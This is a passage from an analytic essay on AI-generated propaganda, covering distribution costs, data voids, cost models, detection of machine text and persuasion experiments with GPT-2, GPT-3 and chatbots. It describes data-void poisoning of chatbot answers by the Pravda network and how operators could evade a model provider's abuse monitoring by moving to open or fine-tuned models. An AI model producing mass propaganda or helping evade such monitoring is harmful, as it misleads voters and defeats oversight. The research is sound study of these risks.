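The third fear was that a model could write a different message for every voter. Simon, Altay and Mercier answered that a tailored message still has to reach its target, and that generative AI does not make delivery cheaper. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the same argument about disinformation generally in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). They accepted that generative AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create and may help propagandists write for foreign cultures. But they wrote that getting disinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it,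 and that generative AI "does nothing to reduce this cost".

An operation can get an audience by paying for advertisements, spending months building accounts that people follow, or persuading someone popular to share its material. Even a large budget does not guarantee success. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) reports that the US military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on information campaigns in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed success. In an American field experiment that Simon and Altay describe, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, but the advertisements had minimal effect on them.

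Tailoring messages to individual readers does not seem to change this much. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but tailored ones did no better than generic ones. However, they gave up an argument that Simon, Altay and Mercier had made in 2023, that language models have no direct information about their users. By 2025 some chatbots remembered users' preferences, and GPT-4 could guess a person's location and occupation from their public posts.

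Simon and Altay also accept that conversations with chatbots can change people's minds, for example by weakening their belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers who found this paid people to take part. Outside an experiment, someone has to get a sceptical stranger to start the conversation and stay in it, which costs more per person than traditional campaigning.

The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe are the most serious challenge to the argument about distribution, because the agents in them could build the audience themselves. Simon and Altay's section on agents deals mainly with AI companions. They add that platforms often detect large influence operations and that, to their knowledge, no adversary has taken control of Meta's recommendation system. But someone who runs fake accounts doesn't need to control that system if it will recommend their posts.

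DiResta, who predicted an infinite supply of disinformation in 2020, has moved towards this view. In a 2026 essay, summarised in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026), she argued that AI propaganda is often meant simply to go viral, and that posts spread because they are shocking, funny or familiar, whether or not people believe them. If a platform gives free distribution to whatever gets a reaction, an operator who can cheaply try a thousand versions may also reach more people. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It studied misleading posts on X that users had annotated through Community Notes, and found that AI-generated images and video drew more passive engagement than other kinds. Users who examined these posts also agreed on a correction more readily.

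The sceptics have not really answered this reply. They may not need to yet, since by October 2026 researchers had found no clear evidence of autonomous swarms working at scale.

### Where reliable text is scarce

The argument from existing supply should fail on topics where there is little to read. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic that people ask about but reliable sources barely cover. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI-generated content could have more impact in data voids, though they see no reason why it would outperform authentic content.

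Chatbots have made data voids more important, because they can take an answer from a page that no human visits. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) contradicts the sceptics by calling writing the "main bottleneck" of campaigns that pose as ordinary citizens. It warns that propagandists could flood the web before a referendum with material that an AI assistant will find and cite. It refers to an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in a third of their answers.

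*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a much smaller effect. Its researchers tested four chatbots from two countries with 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims, repeating each prompt several times and collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network, often with a warning. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their study was small and used only English, but it suggests that extra text affects chatbots' answers mainly where no better source exists, which fits the sceptics' reasoning.

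Small languages and poorer countries may have many such gaps. Simon, Altay and Mercier said that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies and that they could not rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Simon and Altay later warned against assuming that people in poorer countries are more gullible, and cited a study of India in which about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. They acknowledged, however, that institutions such as a free press are often weaker in these countries, and called for more research.

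In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues questioned the sceptics' explanation after interviewing 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. They had expected deceptive deepfakes and found few. Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. These social limits restrain a local consultant far more than a foreign government. Daepp and colleagues also found that AI helped people work across languages and vary their posts to escape detection. Both could make it easier to reach an audience, a difficulty the sceptics had treated as fixed.

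### How later evidence can test this view

The clearest test is an operation that greatly increases its output without gaining followers, advertising money or popular allies. If the sceptics are right, its audience will stay about the same. If cheap text transforms propaganda, the audience should grow. Those who think cheap text mainly saves labour would expect a smaller payroll, but have no particular reason to expect the extra text to fail.

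The sceptics' reasoning also implies that posts from the same batch of model output will draw very different audiences depending on who publishes them. Extra text should matter most on obscure topics, in small languages and in the first hours after an event, when people are searching and there is little to find. Neither of the other views singles out these cases.

The volume of machine-written text could grow enormously without contradicting the sceptics, because a publisher whose articles cost almost nothing can profit even if each one has only a handful of readers. A series of newcomers winning large audiences through volume alone would be evidence against them. If agents learned to build followings cheaply, distribution would no longer be the limit, and the sceptics would have to rely on their argument about demand.

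## The view that text generation mainly saves labour

A third view is that propagandists who start using a language model do the same work in fewer hours, and that new kinds of operator are rare. Investigators at AI companies, who can see what propagandists ask chatbots to do, are among those who hold this view. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian operation. Its investigators wrote that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

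OpenAI had reported much the same for two years. In 2024 its investigator Ben Nimmo said that operators were still using human writers and mixing their work with machine writing, according to the Los Angeles public radio station LAist. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) described groups that added AI to their existing tools instead of building new workflows around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) listed websites and social media accounts among those tools.

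Much of the work that operators give to chatbots is office work. The Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, wrote that those reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing. He added that the group's local employees, who did not know whom they worked for, seem to have produced most of its original content. Some people who use chatbots this way were already professionals. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, mentions Iranian state propagandists who drafted the doctrine for their campaigns with Anthropic's model Claude, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to write articles.

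These cases are good evidence that familiar operators were doing the same kind of work as before, but not that they needed fewer staff to do it. OpenAI also sees only the operators who use its services, and it has a commercial reason to welcome the conclusion that its product changed little. The economics of writing provide a separate check.

### When a machine-written post is cheaper

Suppose an operator pays writers an hourly wage $w$, and each writes $h$ posts an hour. A post then costs $w/h$. With a language model, the same employee reviews $r$ outputs an hour, each output costs $c$ to generate, and a share $p$ of them is good enough to publish. The operator pays for the rejected outputs too, so a usable post costs

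$$\frac{w/r + c}{p}$$

The machine is cheaper when this is less than $w/h$. Multiplying both sides by $ph/w$ gives the condition

$$p > \frac{h}{r} + \frac{ch}{w}$$

As an invented example, if a worker earns $10 an hour and can write five posts or review 25 outputs in that time, and each output costs $0.002 to generate, then a handwritten post costs $2.00 and the break-even share is 0.2 + 0.001, or about 20%.

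| Usable share of outputs | Cost of a usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.02 | about twice as much |
| 20.1% | $2.00 | the same |
| 50% | $0.80 | 60% less |
| 75% | $0.54 | 73% less |
| 100% | $0.40 | 80% less |

The price of generating text hardly matters here, since making it free would lower the break-even share by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining cost is the wage of the person who reads the outputs, which limits how much the operator can save. Even with a model that never fails, the operator pays 40 cents a post, or a fifth of a cent if nobody checks the outputs.

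Goldstein and colleagues made this calculation in their 2023 report but left out the generation cost, because an operator who uses a public model, or reuses one for many campaigns, pays little more than the electricity. The condition then becomes $r/h > 1/p$. If 20% of outputs are usable, using the model costs no more than writing by hand as long as a person can read at least five posts in the time it takes to write one. They called this a very moderate assumption, though they were considering "possibly unsophisticated" operations that could tolerate weak text.

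### Musser's estimates

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) replaced the single numbers with ranges. Micah Musser, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, had also worked on the report by Goldstein and colleagues, so the two calculations are not independent. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. One of these farms, Cyber Front Z, expected 200 comments per shift. Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists review posts than write them, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers using AI assistants. Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges.

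A post written by a person cost $0.44 on average. Using the model became cheaper than this once about 25% of its outputs were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). Most of the uncertainty in that threshold came from the figure borrowed from programmers. A very reliable model cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%.

GPT-3 was probably past the break-even point. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers had it write 18 propaganda articles and judged only two irrelevant to the intended claim, a success rate of 89%. The experiment tested articles rather than tweets, and relevance is a low standard, but 89% is well above the 25% needed to break even. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the open question is how much the savings matter to the people who run operations.

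The savings from text generation are modest for a state. With a model whose output was usable 75% of the time, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded 10 million posts in the data Twitter released on state-linked accounts for October 2018 to December 2021. By that count, one of the world's largest programmes would have saved around a million dollars a year, though Musser considers the count far too low.

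Musser also asked whether the maker of a hosted model could cancel out the savings by catching abusers. Musser assumed that after each detection, one of the operator's employees would spend between half an hour and two hours opening a new account. If the only alternative were writing by hand, the maker would have to detect about 4% of all outputs to make the operator give up a model whose outputs were usable 75% of the time. Detecting fewer than one output in a thousand would make almost no difference.

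An open model weakens this deterrent because the operator can switch to it and avoid monitoring. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one and both produce usable text more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Without an open model, monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million. These figures vary enormously with the assumptions. Musser also considered an operator who spends $600 fine-tuning an open model to match a hosted one. If the host detects one output in a thousand, the fine-tuned model is cheaper for any campaign of more than about 130,000 posts.

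Training a model from scratch is almost never worth the money. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and at that price a new model would become cheaper than the fine-tuned open model only after about 410 million posts. The Chinese government's comment writers would together produce that many within a year, but they are many separate officials, and no single office would recover the cost. Musser's result suggests that China and Russia had little financial reason to train such a model, even if they could.

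Cost may not determine which methods propagandists use. A firm that sells influence operations keeps whatever it saves, but a government department whose standing depends on the size of its staff could lose status if it needed fewer writers. Musser also doubts that propagandists look for the cheapest method. They were slow to take up deepfakes, and ease of use seemed to affect their choices more than technical quality. This would help explain why OpenAI keeps finding them on ChatGPT, where it can see them, years after open models became cheaper in theory.

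### Writing as a share of the budget

These savings apply only to writing. If writing takes up 20% of an operation's budget and its cost falls by 70%, total spending falls by 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The 20% is again illustrative, and the real share is hard to establish because operators rarely publish accounts. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

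The budget of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm behind the Louisiana hoax, gives a rough upper limit on the savings. According to a press report that Musser used, the agency had an estimated budget of $10 million and 600 employees in 2014, with half the money set aside for cash payments, probably salaries. If every employee had been a writer, a 70% cut in the cost of writing would have saved 35% of the budget. Some employees must have done other jobs, so the actual saving would have been smaller.

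More recent leaks show how much operators spend on distributing text. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners analysed the financial tables of Politology, a Russian organisation also known as the Company. The Company often recorded spending more than $300,000 a month to publish articles in media outlets it didn't own, paying up to $600 per article in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. OpenAI's investigators found signs that the Russian operation they exposed in October 2026 had links to the Company.

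In Argentina, its agents claimed to have spent $283,000 placing about 250 articles between June and October 2024, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). That is roughly $1,130 an article. At the $10 hourly wage used above, eight hours of writing would have added $80 to each.

The agents may have inflated these sums. Most of the Argentine outlets said they had received no money, and the two sources who admitted being paid gave amounts far below those in the documents. According to Forbidden Stories, some entries reached $3,100 for a single article, in a country where journalists typically earn less than $700 a month. But if intermediaries or the agents kept the difference, whoever funded the campaign still paid the full sums, and using a language model to write the articles would not have saved that money.

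Advertising and influencers show a similar imbalance. For *Influence by Design* (2025), CheckFirst examined leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor. CheckFirst estimated that Meta earned at least $338,000 from the agency's advertisements in the European Union after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023. The advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks, so each click cost at least $2.75, about six times Musser's average for a handwritten post. CheckFirst still considered the campaign cheap for the millions of users it reached.

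In South Africa, the Company's accounts list an average of $150 per post for nearly a dozen influencers, one of whom confirmed the rates to Forbidden Stories. Researchers cited by the news organisation Vera Files estimated that political influencer campaigns around the 2022 Philippine elections cost 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos (about $11 million to $27 million), depending on the type of contract.

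However, some promotion can be bought at relatively low cost. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested services that sell fake engagement and found that they could still be used to manipulate the response to advertisements. Fake comments on Instagram reached 340% of the expected number within 72 hours, while none arrived on TikTok. An operation that relies on bought comments and its own fake accounts probably spends a larger share of its money on writing than one that pays editors and influencers. It would therefore gain more from a language model, but part of the audience it buys is other fake accounts.

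### Whether cheaper writing brings in new operators

The 14% saving applies to an operator who already has a budget, but Goldstein and colleagues expected lower costs to bring in newcomers as well. Someone with no staff is limited by their own time, and if the work takes little enough of it, they can do as a hobby what would otherwise require an organisation. At the speeds in the example above, writing 10,000 posts by hand takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. With a model whose outputs are usable 80% of the time, reviewing enough outputs to get 10,000 usable posts takes 500 hours. Publishing everything unread takes almost no time and costs about $20.

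Musser's calculation cannot be used to judge whether text generation would bring in new propagandists. It models whether an existing propaganda outlet, which has already paid for its people and infrastructure, should adopt the technology.

In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, argued that the scale was new and described an ability to "develop and deliver" disinformation with unprecedented efficiency and speed. The same article reported leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A technology company is a different kind of operator from a troll farm, but it has engineers and money, so this example does little to show that text generation lets people without either run such operations.

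Those who expect labour savings can reply that a newcomer still has to obtain accounts and find readers. This is the sceptics' argument about distribution, and without it the labour-saving view has no strong reason to rule out newcomers. The view can more easily explain growing output, because an operator can use the saved hours to publish more with the same staff. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, whereas researchers had expected more sophisticated operations. Large efforts also still require substantial resources. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese law-enforcement campaign as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

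The most useful evidence would be one operator's payroll, output and promotion spending from before and after it adopted a language model. Fewer writing hours per post, with the same clients and methods, would support the labour-saving view. If the operator spent the saved wages on promotion and gained readers, that would count against the idea that demand sets a firm limit, because a lack of money would have been holding it back.

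If text generation transforms propaganda rather than mainly saving labour, many individuals or small groups, with no state or paying client behind them, should be running campaigns that used to need an office full of writers. A count of exposed operations is a poor way to look for them, because investigators concentrate on states and large contractors and could easily miss a person working alone with an open model. A list of only familiar names therefore supports the labour-saving view less than it appears to, while a steady stream of newcomers would be strong evidence against that view.

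## Whether readers can recognise machine-written news and are persuaded by it

All three views assume that a language model can write text good enough to publish. If readers recognised machine-written news at once, or were not persuaded by it, its price and distribution would matter little. Researchers began testing readers' responses before OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3.

### The GPT-3 news test

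Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from Newser, a website that summarises other outlets' stories, and had eight versions of GPT-3 write the rest. The versions ranged from 125 million parameters to the full 175 billion. Each prompt began with three complete news articles, because without them GPT-3 tended to treat the opening of a story as a tweet and write replies to it. Each version wrote five articles per title. Software kept the one closest in length to the human original, which was about 200 words, so that the researchers could not pick the most convincing one.

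About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each version and were paid $12. They read 25 articles, roughly half of them written by people, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so someone who guesses scores about 50%. Another group judged articles from a deliberately bad model, which was small, was given no example articles to imitate and produced more random text. If this group had also done badly, it would probably have been because people weren't paying attention.

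| Model that wrote the machine articles | Readers' accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3, 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
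| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Accuracy fell unevenly as the models grew. Participants spent more time on the larger models' articles, so carelessness doesn't explain the fall. Earlier research found that people are better at spotting machine text in longer passages, so Brown and colleagues repeated the test with 12 world-news stories from Reuters and GPT-3 versions averaging 498 words. The quiz showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and included comprehension questions to encourage closer reading. Accuracy was 88% for the bad model and again 52% for GPT-3.

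### What 52% means

An interval of 49% to 54% is compatible with pure guessing. A score of 52% also does not show that readers caught half of the machine-written articles, because a participant who judged every article to be human-written would score about 50% without catching any.

Recognition also varied widely between articles. The hardest to recognise was about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. Only 12% of those who gave a verdict identified it as machine-written, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the article contradicts itself. In the subtitle, opponents of gay marriage are leaving to form their own denomination, but in the body, the people leaving are those who opposed stricter rules against it. GPT-3 also wrote that the Evangelical United Brethren broke away from the church in 1968, when they actually merged with the Methodists that year to create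 it.

The article that readers most easily recognised as machine-written was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who had promised to wear the same tuxedo to every awards ceremony. GPT-3's version described this as a promise not to change as a person, said he had worn a paper bag over his head, and included an invented argument in which the journalist Megyn Kelly told him three times in a row that he could change his mind. Even so, 39% of those who gave a verdict thought a person had written it.

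Participants were told not to look anything up, so the test measured whether GPT-3's articles sounded like those on a news site. The Methodist article did, although an editor could have caught it by checking one date. Since ordinary readers rarely check dates, the 52% figure is a fair guide to their first impressions in 2020, at least for articles under a genuine headline. It is little help in judging how GPT-3's articles would have fared with fact-checkers or readers who knew the subject.

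### Credible stories from GPT-2

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) tested whether readers found news articles by the earlier model GPT-2 credible. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, had provided early access to the model. It was given one or two sentences from a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and people rated the credibility of the resulting articles. Readers found text from the smallest of three versions much less credible than the Times story, but rated text from the medium and large versions as equally credible, and in one case as more credible. A reader can believe a story while suspecting that a machine wrote it, so these ratings and the GPT-3 quiz measure slightly different things.

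Kreps and her co-authors also tested whether such stories changed opinions. They used articles on immigration from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Participants read the original, GPT-2's version, or GPT-2's version with a notice that AI had written it. Democrats found the Huffington Post's story most credible and Republicans preferred the one from Fox News, although the stories did not carry the outlets' names. None of the stories, whether written by people or by GPT-2, changed attitudes toward immigration. Kreps and her colleagues concluded that credible stories do not necessarily persuade readers, at least on the topics they studied.

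### Readers who know the style

The people who took these early tests had hardly ever seen machine-written text. Many readers now see it every day, but most studies still find them bad at recognising it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026. Only two of their 24 estimates of how well people recognise machine-written text were clearly above chance. One of the two came from an experiment with conversations, in which participants who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning.

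None of the studies in the review dealt specifically with news articles. Ramos's method also makes skilled readers hard to detect, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each judge had read. In one study, two people who rated applications to a physical-therapy programme recognised machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result did not count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them.

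Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, tested news texts from six models, including GPT-4o and several small open models. They concluded that readers cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the news, but their evidence is weak. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The reported figures are also inconsistent. If 1,054 participants had each rated at least five texts, as the method description states, they would have made more than 5,000 judgments, but Loth and colleagues counted 2,318.

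*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a test in which nine paid participants judged whether articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written. Half the articles came from American publications such as the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal, and language models wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles. In the first batch, the four participants who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were nearly guessing. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average.

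The other five often used chatbots for writing or editing. They flagged 93% of the machine-written articles in the same batch and about 4% of the human ones. They judged 300 articles in all, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Some of these articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that none of the five had used before, and others had been rewritten to disguise their origin.

These experienced readers knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while models use "notes" or "explains". People without their experience took any fancy word as a sign of a machine and expected humans to write better grammar, although humans make more mistakes.

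The five readers were a small group and not typical chatbot users. One of the first annotators had done almost perfectly, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more with similar backgrounds. One of the five recognised only 17% of o1-pro's articles, and none after the model had disguised them, because this reader assumed that informal writing was human. The majority vote corrected such errors, but people usually read the news alone, without that check.

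Experience probably explains much of the contrast with 2020, though the models changed as well. GPT-3 continued the style of its prompt. Companies have since trained chatbots to answer in a consistent style, which regular users can learn. They seem to learn it quickly. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, one by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after every pair whether they had been right became more accurate over 17 pairs, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Those without this feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

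Software has improved at recognising machine-written text faster than readers have. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people as machine-written. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recognised who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and the best model of November 2026 did so with 94% accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon did less well on mixed text, identifying the machine's part in the prose 79% of the time when a model had written or polished a text based on a person's ideas. Editors and platforms can run such a check on everything they receive, but someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to.

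Whether readers can recognise machine-written text is a separate question from whether they believe it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues with 697 people in five countries. The participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, but they were good at recognising false tweets. They scored 0.92 on false tweets written by people and 0.89 on those written by GPT-3, so GPT-3's false tweets were slightly harder to recognise as false.

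### Propaganda written by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with real propagandists. Musser took the 89% success rate from this experiment. The researchers chose six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or other investigators had traced to covert campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They summed up the main point of each in a sentence, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, or that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Several of the six statements are false or debatable.

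For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences that made the original article's point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style and length. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs that were too long or too short, but did not select for quality.

In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent first rated the statements for four of the topics without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the comparison. Respondents then read articles on the other two topics, written by either the propagandists or GPT-3, and rated the statements for those topics.

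| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's best article per topic from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's by 19.1, or 83% as much. After a person removed the two GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended claim, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Editing the prompt had a similar effect. The researchers corrected the English in its example articles and replaced the propagandists' sentences with their own clear statement of the point.

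The figure of 52.7%, which puts GPT-3 ahead of the propagandists, is less reliable because the "best" article on each topic was the one that produced the most agreement in this same survey. Choosing the highest of three results selects partly for luck, so a new group of readers would probably have agreed somewhat less often. A propagandist who wanted the same advantage would have to test the articles on an audience first.

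The original propaganda was also a low standard of comparison, since only 38.7% of respondents found it trustworthy and 52.4% thought it well written. GPT-3 did at least as well on both measures. Goldstein and colleagues thought their results were probably a lower limit, because newer models write better and a campaign can show people many articles. The first reason is plausible, but the second depends on people seeing the articles and on later ones adding to the effect, which the experiment didn't test.

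GPT-3's articles moved opinion by 19 points, while GPT-2's stories on immigration had not moved it at all. The questions differed as well as the models. Few Americans had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia would pay for the wall, and an article asserting this gave them a reason to agree. Most already had a view on immigration, and the original human-written stories did not change it either, which suggests that the topic mattered more than the quality of the writing.

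### Chatbots that argue

Some of the largest experiments since then have tested persuasion in conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions in the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so a 10-point shift would become 15.1 points with the best training. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference.

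The successful methods worked mainly by getting the model to put more information into the conversation. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that these methods also made the information less accurate. This trade-off would deter an honest campaign more than a propagandist. About two fifths of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

Conversation was also roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The strongest evidence of persuasion therefore concerns propaganda delivered through conversation, which requires the target to keep replying. The forecast did not mention this form, and the uses that GPT-3 listed in July 2020 were mostly published text.

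*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people, and an earlier one in which readers found political arguments by language models as convincing as human ones. For their own study, Jose and colleagues asked three models to write propaganda and used a classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, to judge the results. It labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, and a standing instruction not to produce any made no difference. The articles made heavy use of name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear, but the study did not test how well these techniques worked on readers.

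### Paid readers and real ones

Survey respondents read an article because someone has asked them to, and nothing more interesting appears beside it on the screen. The same people might scroll past it on a social network.

Using a comparison group that reads nothing also makes the effect look larger than it would be in a real propaganda campaign. In the GPT-3 experiment, the 19 points are the difference between reading a claim at some length and not seeing it at all. Respondents also gave their opinions straight after reading, when some may simply have repeated the article's claim. In an election, they would have heard the other side as well, possibly on the same day. The Georgetown survey on sanctions against China had the same weakness. An operation that already employs writers would care more that GPT-3 was 3.9 points behind the propagandists before any editing.

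The effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people who read an article multiplied by its effect on those readers. Suppose that an article appears in front of 1% of voters and that a tenth of them read it. If it moves them as much as GPT-3's articles moved the survey's respondents, agreement among all voters rises by

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 19.1 = 0.019 \text{ percentage points}$$

or about one voter in 5,000. The reach is invented, but the comparison it allows is useful. The best editing and selection in the experiment increased GPT-3's effect from 19.1 to 28.3 points, or by about half. Finding twice as many readers would have done more.

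This fits the sceptics' argument about distribution. It also helps explain how the large effects in surveys and the minimal effect of political advertisements in the field experiment they cite can both be correct. Josh Goldstein, who led the GPT-3 experiment, also warned against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI, as quoted in ISPR's *Study* (2024), a research society's post about the work.

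Some studies have come closer to real conditions. Researchers at Clemson University tested articles that a Russian-linked website had published before and after it adopted AI, though their respondents also read them in a survey. In the experiment with emails to American state legislators, the recipients did not know they were taking part and had plenty of other mail to read. But the experiment counted replies, which show that a legislator's office took an email seriously, not that the legislator changed position.

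### A study that could settle it

Writing quality has not been a serious obstacle since GPT-3. Inexperienced readers could mistake its text for human writing, and with a little editing it was as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. Nobody has shown how many readers now have the skill of Russell's five experts, or whether such people notice machine-written text when they aren't looking for it. It is also unclear how much this text changes the beliefs of people who are free to ignore it.

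A field experiment on a social network could answer both questions. The platform would randomly assign consenting users to see posts by people, posts by a language model or neither, from the same accounts and mixed into their normal feeds. The posts could make true but little-known claims, so that nobody would be misled. Weeks later, in a survey that appeared unrelated, researchers would ask all three groups about those claims, and only then ask whether they had noticed anything odd about the writing.

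Such a study would have to be very large. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the share who would agree anyway. Take $p$ as 25%, close to the figure in the GPT-3 experiment, and suppose again that one user in ten reads the posts. An effect of 19.1 points on readers then shrinks to 1.9 points across the group, and detecting it takes about 8,100 people per group. The difference of 3.9 points between GPT-3 and the propagandists shrinks to 0.39, which would take more than 190,000 per group. University researchers could perhaps recruit enough people to learn whether machine-written posts have any effect, but only a platform could find out whether they work better or worse than human ones.

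## Whether amateurs and open models drove the spread

GPT-3 could write a passable news article in July 2020, but few people could use it. The forecast that talented amateurs would train similar models depended on what OpenAI let them do with GPT-3 and how soon someone released a comparable model that anyone could download.

### OpenAI's early rules

Developers had to apply for access to GPT-3, and those who got it had to pass a second review before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. The company worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could reduce the risk by restricting the topics, limiting the length of the text or having a person check it.

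The blog post *Autoregressive Propaganda* quotes OpenAI's list of disallowed uses. The list probably dates from 2021, because the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that the company clarified its ban on tweet and Instagram generators that February. OpenAI also disallowed automatic posting on social media, automated writing of news articles and tools for influencing political opinions. Only trusted customers writing for themselves could generate bulk articles meant to attract search traffic. An amateur who followed these rules could do little of what the forecast predicted.

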